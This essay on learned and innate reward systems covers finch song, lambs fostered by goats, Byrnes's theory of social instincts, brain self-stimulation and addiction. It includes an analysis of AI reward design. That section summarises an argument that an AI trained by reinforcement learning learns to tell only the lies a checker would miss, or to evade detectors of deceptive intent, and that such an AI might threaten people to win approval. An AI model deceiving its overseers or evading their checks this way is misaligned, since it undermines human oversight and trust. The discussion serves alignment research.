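On this account, the bird inherits the rule and learns $s^*$ from its tutor. Its genes also limit what it will store. In *Mind the gap*, Araki, Bandi and Yazaki-Sugiyama (2016) had Bengalese finches raise young zebra finches. The young birds learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps of zebra finch song.

*Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, 2016) tested whether dopamine signals how well a song matches the bird's standard. As adult males sang, a computer played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over one syllable on some renditions, so the bird seemed to hear itself make a mistake. The team recorded 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, 17 of which fired less after a distorted syllable and more when the syllable was undistorted. Of the 14 neurons traced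 to Area X, the song-specialized part of the striatum, 13 behaved this way.

These neurons did not react when a silent bird heard recordings of its own distorted song. The distortion therefore mattered only as feedback on the bird's singing, not as an unpleasant sound in itself.

The neurons' responses also depended on recent performance. In ten birds, the researchers distorted one syllable about 49% of the time and another about 20% of the time. Suppose a clean syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0. A bird that has learned these odds expects 0.51 from the first syllable and 0.80 from the second, which gives the following prediction errors.

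| How often the syllable is distorted | This time | Prediction error | Measured change in firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Clean | +0.49 | +67% |
| 20% | Clean | +0.20 | +22% |
| 49% | Distorted | −0.51 | −59% |
| 20% | Distorted | −0.80 | −63% |

The increases follow the prediction well. The decreases barely differ, perhaps because a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero. The bird compares its song both with its ultimate goal and with the quality it expects from recent practice (Simons Foundation, *How Practice Makes Perfect*, 2017).

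Those birds were adults hearing artificial mistakes, whereas Kasdin and colleagues measured dopamine in Area X as six young males practiced naturally. They compared each rendition of a syllable with the version the bird eventually sang as an adult. Dopamine rose after unusually close renditions for 24 of 25 syllables and fell after unusually distant ones for all 25. Within a day, the song also tended to move toward the variants that had come with more dopamine.

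This is good evidence that dopamine guides practice, but weaker evidence that the standard is the tutor's song. If dopamine shapes the song, the adult version will resemble whatever dopamine favored, wherever the standard came from. There is some further support for the tutor's song as the standard, because when a young bird was adding an element of its tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with that element came with more dopamine.

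Researchers still don't know how a memory becomes a reward signal. Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is its own reward*, propose that one circuit both stores the song and detects mistakes. In their model, the circuit receives the tutor's song along with timing signals from the areas that control singing, and it gradually learns to cancel the sound it expects at each moment. When the bird later sings correctly, the circuit stays nearly quiet, and any remaining activity measures the error. The version of the model that learned through inhibitory neurons best matched recordings from adult finches, and its error signal trained a simple reinforcement learning program to copy real songs.

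In Asterisk, Marblestone compares the bird's song evaluator to one of Byrnes's short-term predictors. The comparison is loose if Gong and colleagues are right, because the circuit they describe learns to predict a sound rather than an innate reaction. Either way, part of the bird's reward function is learned. This is an exception to the idea that the genome specifies the whole objective, though the genome still determines what kind of target the bird can learn and when.

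### Singing to a female

The dopamine signal changes when the male sings to a female. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) compared males singing alone with the same males singing to a female. With the female present, the difference between dopamine responses to clean and distorted syllables fell by about half, from an average score of 7.4 to 3.4, and her calls became a source of reward. When she called during his song, dopamine in Area X rose more than twice as much as when she called while he was silent. Recorded calls and knocking sounds from a loudspeaker had no reliable effect.

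Thirsty males also showed weaker behavioral and dopamine responses to a light that signaled water when they were singing to a female. Courtship thus changes which events are rewarding, as hunger does. Roeser and colleagues suggest that the hypothalamus might set these priorities, but they did not test this. The bird keeps its stored song throughout, so it can go back to practicing when the female leaves.

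### Lambs raised by goats

An experiment with sheep and goats directly tested what happens to an innate drive when an animal is raised by another species. In *Mothers determine sexual preferences*, Kendrick and colleagues (1998) gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep. Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* reports that there were 21 lambs and 18 kids.

Keith Kendrick explained the design in a 2002 lecture, *Is having a good parent more important than having good genes?* The fostered animals lived in mixed groups, so they could always see and meet their own species. Some grew up with a sibling of their own species and others with one of their foster mother's species. Sheep and goats raised by their own mothers in the same groups served as controls. Once the animals matured, the researchers let them choose daily among tethered males and females of both species.

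The controls chose only their own species. Fostered males almost always chose to socialize and mate with females of their foster mother's species, whether or not they had a sibling of their own species. They also preferred photographs of the foster species' faces. They mated with their own species when they had no alternative. Fostered females' preferences shifted in the same direction, but less.

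The researchers then moved the fostered animals into flocks of their own species. *Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that the males' preferences had hardly changed after three years, while the females came to mate only with their own species within one to two years, though they kept some social interest in the other. Adult testosterone does not explain the difference, since males castrated within two days of birth showed the same mating preference when they later received a short course of the hormone. Kendrick and colleagues think the difference comes from sex hormones acting on the brain before or soon after birth.

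Fostering shifted play and grooming toward the foster species, but aggression, climbing, browsing and calls stayed typical of the animal's own species. The males' sexual motivation was also normal, but it was directed at the foster species. This defeats the purpose of the drive, because sheep and goats very rarely produce healthy young together. In ordinary flocks the same learning rule works well, since a lamb's mother is nearly always a sheep. The objective is therefore stable partly because of the genome and partly because the environment reliably supplies the right example.

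### When to stop learning

Closing the sensitive period protects a good target from later experience. A young finch hears its own clumsy song thousands of times. If its target song moved 1% of the way toward each rendition it heard, then after 100 identical bad renditions the gap between its singing and the target would have shrunk by $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The bird would earn more reward without singing any better.

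The cost is that an early mistake becomes hard to correct. Let $e$ be the chance that an animal learns the wrong target during the sensitive period. If learning then stops, a share $e$ of animals stay wrong for life. If learning continues, let $q$ be the daily chance that a right target gives way to a wrong one, and $c$ the daily chance that a wrong one gives way to a right one. In the long run, the share with the wrong target is

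$$\frac{q}{q+c}.$$

With $q=1\%$ and $c=10\%$, that is about 9%. Stopping is better if 2% of animals start out wrong, and worse if 20% do. This assumes that mistakes matter equally at all ages.

Some animals fall between these extremes. Chicks can form a new attachment but tend to return to the old one, and fostered female sheep and goats eventually adjust to the animals they live with. An innate preference for faces and animal-like motion lowers $e$ by making a chick more likely to form its first attachment to a hen.

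Developers who let an AI system learn part of its objective would face the same tradeoff. They would have more control over its early experience than evolution has over a gosling's, and they could test what it had learned before stopping the updates. But if they fixed only the learning rule and did not choose the early data, they would be relying on that data to supply the right target, as the lambs relied on their mothers.

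## Human social instincts: a proposal for attaching fixed drives to learned concepts

An imprinted gosling follows something it can see, but people also react to things they cannot sense directly, such as a rumor about a friend or a famine in a country they have never visited. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes how fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem could respond to such things. He posted a first version online in 2024 and the latest preprint in May 2026. The proposal starts with fear of spiders, which is simpler than any social feeling but raises the same problem.

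### From a spider to the thought of a spider

According to Byrnes, when a small dark thing skitters across the edge of your vision, an innate detector in the brainstem, probably in or near the superior colliculus, responds to the pattern of motion and makes you jittery. The detector is crude, so it also fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and it can miss a venomous spider that sits still.

The detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns your eyes and head toward the spider and forces your thoughts onto what you see. The spider is then the concept active in your cortex when learning happens. Without this reflex, a learning algorithm that linked the current thought to the current reaction would make you nervous about Taylor Swift if you were daydreaming about her when the spider appeared.

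A short-term predictor does the learning. It receives signals from many cortical neurons and learns which of them go with the innate reaction. Byrnes describes this in words, but a standard learning rule captures it. Let $x_i$ be 1 when concept $i$ is active and 0 when it isn't, and let $w_i$ be the strength of its connection to the predictor. The predictor's output is

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i x_i,$$

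and each connection then changes by

$$\Delta w_i=g\,\eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_i.$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the innate detector fires and 0 if it doesn't, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a gate that is 1 when learning is on and 0 when it is off. The rule finds the neurons that come to represent spiders, so the genome doesn't need to specify them.

Once the output is strong enough, it can trigger the innate reaction without the detector. This is why you can feel jittery when someone tells you there is a spider behind you. But hearing about a spider doesn't make the detector fire, so without a gate the predictor's output would count as an error. The table shows the connection from the spider concept, with $\eta=0.5$.

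| Event | Does the detector fire? | Connection without a gate | Connection with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a spider | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sees a second spider | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sees a third spider | Yes | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Hears that a spider is behind the sofa | No | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Remembers the spider later | No | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Hears about another one | No | 0.11 | 0.88 |

If the reaction requires an output of 0.5, the ungated learner stops reacting to unseen spiders after hearing about just one. The gated learner keeps reacting, because its learning rate falls to zero when the innate evidence is missing.

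Byrnes describes the gate in two ways. In the spider example, learning is on whenever you are paying attention to what you see. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), a predictor for detecting people updates only when an innate person detector fires. This narrower gate protects what the predictor has learned, but it also keeps it from learning from most of the evidence against a bad association. Suppose you saw all three spiders in the cellar, so the predictor split the credit between "spider" and "cellar", giving each a connection of 0.50. With the narrower gate, the cellar keeps its 0.50 however many times you go there and find no spider, because the predictor never learns from those visits. With the wider gate, each of those visits weakens the connection. But looking around the room for a spider you can't find would also weaken your reaction to spiders.

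The narrow gate can't apply to every predictor. A rat that has learned to freeze at a tone paired with shocks gradually stops freezing when the shocks stop, so that predictor must keep learning when the tone plays without a shock. In Byrnes's proposal, the steering subsystem can also temporarily treat a predictor's output as correct, which makes the error zero. This too prevents unlearning, but it means that a false alarm is also treated as correct.

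### Reading another person's feelings

For social instincts, Byrnes starts with innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and certain kinds of touch. They all activate one signal in the steering subsystem, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). He guesses that the neurons that produce this signal are in the medial preoptic area, which also drives mating, parental care and the need for company in mice. A short-term predictor learns to activate the flag too, so it can turn on when you think about a friend who isn't there.

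The steering subsystem then needs some indication of how the other person feels. Byrnes proposes that this comes from predictors that have learned from your own feelings. Your brain constantly receives signals from inside your body, such as your heart rate, and your cortex learns patterns that represent being stressed, happy or in pain. The predictors learn to translate those patterns into signals the steering subsystem can use.

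When the flag turns on, it draws attention away from your body for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of your cortex that represents feelings no longer has to match your own state, so it settles into whatever pattern fits the rest of your current thought, which is about the other person. If you are looking at your boss, Zoe, and she seems stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active and the predictor outputs a stress signal. Because the flag is on, the steering subsystem treats that signal as information about Zoe.

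A different predictor, trained on what you see, might have learned that conversations with Zoe are stressful for *you*. The steering subsystem can therefore receive two signals at once, one indicating that you are tense and another that Zoe is relaxed. The mechanism works only for feelings that have a counterpart in the steering subsystem. You can imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but no innate circuit could use that information.

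*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that empathy needs no special mechanism, because it arises by default from the way mammalian brains work. If eating chocolate is rewarding, a learned model of reward should also respond somewhat to the similar sight of someone else eating it. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains can easily learn different feelings for situations that are only partly alike. Each time you watch someone else eat chocolate, you taste nothing, and this prediction error teaches the model to tell the two situations apart. In his view, empathy can last only if something stops the model from learning at these moments.

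### Sympathy and approval

To turn another person's feelings into a reward, Byrnes adds two more signals. One represents whether you regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and the other is your level of arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. He gives no equation, but his description amounts roughly to

$$r=c\,a\,f\,p.$$

Here $c$ is 1 when the flag is on and 0 otherwise, $a$ is arousal, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $p$ is how pleased the person seems, with negative values for displeasure. If a friend is in pain ($p=-0.6$, $f=1$, $a=0.5$), the reward is −0.3. For a friend whose mood matters more to you ($a=1$), it is −0.6. If an enemy is in the same pain ($f=-1$, $a=0.5$), the reward is +0.3.

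In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divides the results into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | The person is thinking about something else | The person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: you want them to like and admire you |
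| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

Approval Reward requires no extra circuit. A person who makes eye contact or says "hey" strongly activates your innate detectors, and is nearly always thinking about you at that moment. If they look pleased, they are probably pleased with you. A learner that often gets rewards in these moments will come to want people's approval, even though the circuit responds only to their pleasure.

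The theory may also explain why some people crave admiration but feel little compassion. If someone barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact, most of their social rewards will come from people who are thinking about them. Byrnes predicts that people with generally low arousal will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

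Imagined approval is rewarding too, though less than real approval. Byrnes thinks this is the source of pride, and speculates that some people imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day. The idea explains norm-following better than norm enforcement. A commenter on *Social drives 2* (2025) pointed out that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take punishment as a sign of valuing honesty, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes replied that people first get angry when someone makes their lives worse. Others notice this, learn that anger signals disapproval, and start using it to show what they value. He admitted that he hadn't worked out how that initial anger arises.

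Sympathy Reward has an obvious loophole. People can remove the unpleasant feeling by helping a suffering friend, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy or as less than a person. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people ever keep looking than why they look away. He suggests that Approval Reward is part of the answer, since people like to imagine others seeing them as compassionate.

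Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his proposal. He considers the innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid", and feels "pretty good" about control of attention and the brief reading of other people's feelings. He calls the specific social rewards speculative and "oversimplified at best". Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, says in Asterisk that neither its biology nor its algorithms are fully worked out.

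### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes wants to know whether developers could use similar rewards to make an AI care about people. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. A non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Points in a video game and a rating model's score for a chatbot's answer are both behaviorist. Sympathy Reward is non-behaviorist because the thought of a friend suffering is enough to trigger it.

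In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that punishing an AI for lying can teach it not to get caught. Suppose a checker catches 80% of lies, and the AI gains 3 points for a lie that goes undetected, loses 10 for one that is caught, and gets 0 for honesty.

| What the AI distinguishes | Average reward for lying |
|---|---|
| All lies treated alike | −5 |
| Lies the checker would catch | −7 |
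| Lies the checker would miss | +3 |

An AI that treats all lies alike will learn to be honest, but one that can recognize which lies the checker would miss will learn to tell only those. A checker that catches 95% of lies leaves fewer that earn a reward and lowers the average reward for lying to −6.5, but each lie it misses still earns +3.

One objection is that developers could set traps, in which the AI seems able to misbehave unseen but gets caught and penalized. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several failed escapes. Punishment has taught him which escapes fail, but he still wants to be free and will leave if a riot kills the guards and opens the gate. Another objection is that learning algorithms favor simple rules, and "don't lie" is simpler than "don't lie unless nobody will notice". Byrnes answers that game-playing programs already learn exceptions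 of this kind, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue.

The argument is strongest when an AI gets away with lies during training. If early penalties stop it from lying before it finds a lie that works, it never experiences the +3, and its behavior in new situations depends on how it generalizes. Byrnes expects a capable AI to have experienced that some rule-breaking is rewarded, since no checker is perfect. He also concedes that reinforcement learning doesn't always find the most rewarding strategy. He extends the argument to language models only if their abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning, not from learning to predict text.

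If the *intention* to deceive were penalized, every lie in the example would lose the AI 7 points, whether or not the checker caught it. But a detector of intentions can make mistakes. If an AI found a way to think about deception without setting it off, the same table would apply, with undetected thoughts in place of undetected lies. People do something similar when they look away to avoid feeling sympathy. Byrnes therefore considers non-behaviorist rewards necessary for a safe AI trained by reinforcement learning, but not sufficient. He thinks a curiosity reward, which is also non-behaviorist, makes the problem worse.

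### Generalization and sculpting

Byrnes's other terms concern how a reward extends to new situations and how closely an agent's desires come to match it. In an ordinary reinforcement learner, the reward function stays fixed and only the learned values generalize. If the reward function penalized only visible spiders, the learner could end the penalty by closing its eyes. It might fear unseen spiders for a while, but with enough experience it would learn that they bring no penalty. In the brain, according to Byrnes, a short-term predictor generalizes *before* the reward is computed, so the thought of a nearby spider produces a real penalty and the fear lasts. *Reward Function Design* (2025) calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals". It can also turn a reward for doing something into a reward for thinking of doing it, which makes the reward non-behaviorist.

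Byrnes uses "sculpting" to mean how rewards shape an agent's desires. Too much sculpting makes the desires match the reward function so closely that the agent exploits the function's flaws. For example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might eventually threaten people to get it. If there is too little, the desires depend on which experiences came first and may generalize badly to new situations. Byrnes doubts that stopping all updates at a fixed time would work. He is more interested in stopping particular updates in particular situations, as the gate on a predictor does.

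He illustrates this with a supernatural being, Omega, who offers a person a series of secret bargains. At first, pressing a button puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. Later, pressing it destroys a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea. Most people would accept the first bargain and refuse the later one, even though nobody would ever find out. A behaviorist learner that got away with each bargain would become more willing to accept the next. A person, however, feels bad as soon as they imagine the aliens suffering. They learned what suffering is like, and which beings to care about, mostly around other people. Because the gate is closed when nobody is present, the absence of real victims doesn't weaken that response.

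*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes copying some human social instincts but leaving out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward. Sympathy Reward by itself might lead a powerful AI to keep everyone permanently drugged and blissful, so Byrnes hopes that something like Approval Reward would make it respect what people want. An AI might also sympathize with the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

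He says he has gone back and forth for a long time on whether a desire for approval would keep a very powerful AI honest. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but an AI that could never be caught might not picture this. On the other hand, people sometimes behave well because of how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they couldn't manipulate into approving.

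### Evidence from flies, rodents and people

The fruit fly is the clearest example of a brain with many separate teaching signals. In the mushroom body, one set of neurons carries sensory information, mainly about smells. Output neurons combine this information to drive behavior, and dopamine neurons change the connections between the two. These three groups correspond to the inputs, output and teaching signal of a short-term predictor. Marblestone notes that the roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, outside events. Because they reach different compartments of the mushroom body, a fly can learn several things about the same smell at once.

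This supports the idea of many parallel predictors, though Byrnes proposes hundreds or thousands of them in people. It doesn't show that anything in a fly's brain detects another fly's feelings. Mammal brains may also be less neatly organized, since food and water activate largely the same dopamine neurons in mice. Byrnes expects the more specialized teaching signals to come from the edges of the ventral tegmental area, so recordings from its center would not rule out those signals.

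He places most short-term predictors in the amygdala and parts of the striatum. The amygdala fits this role in one respect, since animals with damage there have trouble learning to fear a tone that predicts a shock. But a tone is much simpler than the idea of a friend's disappointment. The salt experiment is better evidence that a learned prediction can reach an innate circuit that evaluates it, though that experiment also involved a simple cue and a taste.

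Researchers may be able to trace how laughter develops from an innate reaction to an abstract one. Byrnes thinks an innate circuit triggers laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in play fighting. Marblestone says researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. If Byrnes is right, predictors gradually learn more abstract combinations of threat and safety, so a baby who laughs at peekaboo can grow into an adult who laughs at a joke about something awkward. The rat experiments support the innate part of this explanation, but they don't show how a joke comes to activate the circuit.

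Rats also help each other. In experiments that Byrnes cites, rats freed trapped rats they were on friendly terms with, but not others, and chose an arm of a maze that benefited another rat. This looks like compassion that depends on whether the other rat is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes points out that there is a simpler explanation. Rats may make particular squeaks when they are happy and may find hearing those squeaks innately rewarding. He found no evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

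Direct evidence from people is scarce. Some surgical patients felt despair or shame during electrical stimulation, which suggests that activity in the steering subsystem can produce a social emotion. But the current also excites nerve fibers passing through from elsewhere, and the patients' reports don't show what normally activates the subsystem's cells.

A psychology experiment offers indirect support for Byrnes's suggestion that people become "friends" in the innate sense partly because thinking about them coincides with good things. USC Dornsife reports that participants came to care more about someone whose happiness had been linked to rewards for the participants, and that the effect outlasted the rewards. The result is also consistent with ordinary conditioning that fades slowly.

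### Can the genome reach a learned concept?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't build a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about death, family or cheating on a partner. He compares the genome to a developer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the developer can't know which part of the network will represent trees, so they can't write code that reads it. Genes can wire a face detector to the eye because the cells of the retina form in predictable places, but they can't wire a detector to a concept that the cortex learns.

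Turner argues against the idea that the concept of a person always forms in roughly the same place, because the brains of people born blind are organized very differently, yet blind people care about others. He initially put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and then lowered it to 3%. He lowered it partly because of an old argument about chicks, whose seemingly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg.

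Byrnes's theory doesn't need the fixed connection to a fixed location that Turner's argument rules out. Genes only have to specify a short-term predictor's teaching signal and where its output goes, and the predictor finds the right neurons by learning. The theory can also account for blind people, since voices and touch can train the predictor. One reader objected to Turner that the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, and so connects its concepts to older fear and reward circuits automatically. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but questioned whether anyone had shown that it works for abstract concepts, a question that also applies to Byrnes's theory.

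They may also disagree about how much the genome specifies. Turner infers that the innate machinery is relatively simple. *The heritability of human values* argues against his side, citing evidence that genes influence what people value. A reply there estimates that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants. Heritability can't settle how much the genome specifies, because genes could affect values without specifying any of them directly, by changing the strength of a few simple drives or how fast a person learns.

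### Affiliation without social instincts

Shir Atzil, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argue that people don't need innate social drives. Babies can't feed themselves or control their own temperature, so they depend on a caregiver for allostasis, the process of anticipating and meeting the body's needs. The caregiver's face, voice and smell reliably come before food, warmth and relief. The baby learns that this combination is rewarding, forms a concept of the caregiver, and later extends it to other people. On this view, social attachment is a skill that any sufficiently helpless learner would acquire.

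They point out that the brain networks involved in social thinking overlap with those that regulate the body, and that some long-range connections in these networks are missing in newborns. Early care also has lasting effects. When attentive rat mothers raise pups born to less attentive ones, the pups grow up to be attentive mothers. But Byrnes thinks the cortex learns from scratch, so he would also expect the cortical networks to be immature at birth. And an innate drive can need good early care to develop normally. None of this evidence concerns the small groups of cells in the hypothalamus where he expects to find social drives.

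Evidence from other animals counts against the strongest form of the view. Chicks hatched in the dark approach animal-like motion before any hen has warmed them, and the cells that later support parenting in mice are present before birth. The view also leaves unclear why attachment would last. If company were rewarding only because it brought food and warmth, adults who can get both themselves should gradually lose interest in company. Atzil and colleagues could reply that people keep regulating each other's bodies throughout life, such as through soothing touch. Babies might also learn most of their social behavior this way while still having a few innate detectors, which would be hard to distinguish from Byrnes's proposal.

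In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes rejects the idea that people inherit mental mechanisms specialized for rules, and argues that cultural evolution explains norms better. Byrnes's theory doesn't require such mechanisms, since Approval Reward would work with whatever a person's friends admire. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and so helped norms spread. People could therefore learn rules from their culture and care about them because of an innate reward.

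Loeb (2025), in *Did Down-Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene-Culture Coevolution?*, accepts that people have social instincts but thinks evolution weakened them. Other animals inherit much of their mating and group behavior, whereas people invent theirs and can change it within a generation or two. Loeb argues that this freedom required weaker instincts, which culture then had to replace. His main example is smell. People who smelled sweat from frightened skydivers showed changed activity in fear-related parts of the brain, although they noticed no difference in the smell. Body odors also seem to affect human sexual behavior only modestly.

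If Loeb is right, the mouse circuits may be a poor guide to people, especially the circuits that depend on pheromones. But a weak sense of smell is limited evidence that instincts in general have weakened, and Byrnes's detectors rely on faces, voices and touch. A reaction too weak to control behavior could still train a predictor. Loeb's account also draws on the abandoned idea of a "reptilian brain".

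### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test would be to look for the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes suggests finding an innate detector, such as one for faces, tracing where it sends its signals, and studying each target in turn. Cells that carry the flag should respond to the sight, sound and touch of another animal, and also when the subject expects company, for instance after a cue that a cagemate is about to arrive. Cells that fired only when another animal was present would be evidence for an innate detector, but not for the generalization that the theory depends on.

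Researchers could test the gate by teaching a mouse that a sound predicts a companion, then playing the sound many times with nobody there. The response of these cells to the sound should weaken under ordinary learning but last under the narrow gate. Another group of mice could hear the sound while interacting with a companion, with the sound no longer predicting the companion's arrival. If the response faded only in that group, it would be good evidence that learning depends on the presence of innate social cues.

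It is harder to test whether an animal can read another's feelings, because it might instead be responding to an innate signal such as a squeak. Researchers could first teach a rat, from its own experience, that a particular light brings relief from discomfort. They could then show it the light shining on another rat, with sound and smell blocked. If the first rat worked to turn the light on for friendly rats but not for hostile ones, a reward for hearing happy squeaks could not explain the result. The same light in an empty cage would serve as a control, since the rat might simply like the light.

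To test the view of Atzil and colleagues, researchers could raise young animals with food, warmth and touch that never coincided with the sight or sound of another animal. If those sights and sounds were rewarding at first contact, the animals could not have learned their value from bodily care. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would help with all these tests by narrowing the list of cells to study, and Byrnes expects one to be possible within years. Researchers would still have to measure when learning switches on or off in living animals.

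## Self-stimulation, drugs and exaggerated cues: how innate rewards fail

The cloth tunnel that partly satisfied isolated mice shows that an animal can be rewarded without getting what the drive evolved to secure. The mismatch can be much larger when an electrode or a drug acts directly on the reward circuit, or when an imitation activates an animal's innate detectors more strongly than the real thing does.

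### Electrodes in the hypothalamus

In the early 1950s, James Olds gave a rat brief electrical pulses through a wire in its brain as it explored an open area. He noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) that rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves.

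In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how hard rats would work for electrical stimulation of the brain. Each press of a pedal delivered at most half a second of current, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. After the first hour, rats pressed about five times an hour or less if the pedal did nothing. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, they often pressed about 5,000 times an hour, and with one in a certain part of the midbrain, the rate reached 7,000. Well-fed rats endured stronger foot shocks to reach the pedal than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would endure to reach food. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

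In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one lever for food and another for brain stimulation, in a short daily session that was their only chance to eat. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of the session stimulating themselves that they starved. The short session made the choice unusually harsh, and rats with food available all day might have found time for both.

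Keramati and Gutkin's formula, which defines reward as a reduction in need, helps explain why the rats did not stop. Suppose a rat's energy level is 4, its set point is 10, and each portion of food adds 2. If drive is the squared distance from the set point, the first three portions give rewards of 20, 12 and 4, and a fourth gives −4 because it takes the rat past its set point. If each press for the electrode instead gives a fixed reward of 10 (an arbitrary number), the reward does not shrink as the rat keeps pressing.

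| Portion or press | Reward from food | Total from food | Reward from electrode | Total from electrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 36 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | −4 | 32 | 10 | 40 |

This rat can get a total reward of at most 36 from food, but it gets 10,000 from a thousand presses. The current produces the reward signal without changing the rat's energy level, so the circuit receives no input indicating that the rat has had enough.

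Not every electrode had this effect. Olds found that a rat with an electrode in the septal area, part of the forebrain, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only about 1,000 times in a whole day when it could press continuously. At some sites, hunger made rats press more. At one site in the striatum, a castrated rat stopped pressing when its testosterone ran low and started again after an injection. Evidently, bodily needs can still regulate the reward from stimulation at some sites.

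### Wanting without liking

Pressing a lever shows only that a rat will work for the stimulation, not that it is in bliss. Olds noticed that the hypothalamic sites where stimulation made rats eat more were usually the ones they pressed fastest to stimulate. This is odd if reward is relief from hunger, since the current seemed to make them hungrier.

In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus in rats and watched their faces as they tasted sugar. Stimulation that made the rats eat did not increase their signs of liking the sugar and, if anything, increased signs of disgust. It made the rats want food without making it taste better.

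Later work attributes wanting and liking to different circuits. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, liking depends on a few small "hedonic hotspots" that are easy to disrupt, while wanting depends on the much larger and more robust dopamine system. An animal can therefore pursue something intensely without enjoying it much.

### Drugs

Addictive drugs act on different proteins, but nearly all of them increase dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, as *Drug addiction* explains. Food also increases it, but how much depends on how hungry the animal is. A drug does so without having to meet any need, although hunger can still influence its effects. Activating hunger neurons in mice reduces the dopamine response to cocaine, and *Parallels and Overlap* notes that hunger can change how animals pursue drugs.

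In *Drugs of abuse hijack a mesolimbic pathway that processes homeostatic need*, Tan, Browne and colleagues (2024) compared drugs with food and water in the same mice. They imaged 111 accumbens neurons of one main type, those with the D1 dopamine receptor, and only five responded to cocaine alone. Most of the cells that responded to cocaine also responded to food or water, but less strongly. Some of these cells responded more and more over five days of cocaine, but not with repeated meals.

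The drugs also interfered with meeting the needs these neurons normally serve. Fasted mice ate less after cocaine or morphine, and water-deprived mice drank less. Silencing accumbens neurons prevented the fall in eating and drinking during repeated drug exposure. However, the researchers injected the drugs, so the mice never chose them over food. The experiment therefore shows how drugs can disrupt natural rewards, but it doesn't show how an animal becomes addicted.

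In 2004, David Redish proposed that drugs also break the learning rule. In temporal-difference learning, the error shrinks as a reward becomes predictable. If a drug adds a surge of dopamine that no prediction can cancel, the error never falls below the size of that surge, $D$:

$$\delta=\max\big(r+\gamma V(\text{next})-V(\text{current})+D,\;D\big).$$

Suppose one cue predicts a pellet worth 1 and another predicts a drug that provides no ordinary reward but has $D=1$. The learner adds half of each error to the cue's value.

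| Trial | Error at the pellet | Value of the pellet cue | Error at the drug | Value of the drug cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 1 | 50 |

The model explains how a drug could come to outweigh everything else, but it predicts too much learning. Under the model, a new cue always gains value when it appears alongside one that already signals cocaine. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that the established cue largely blocked learning about the new one, as it does with ordinary rewards.

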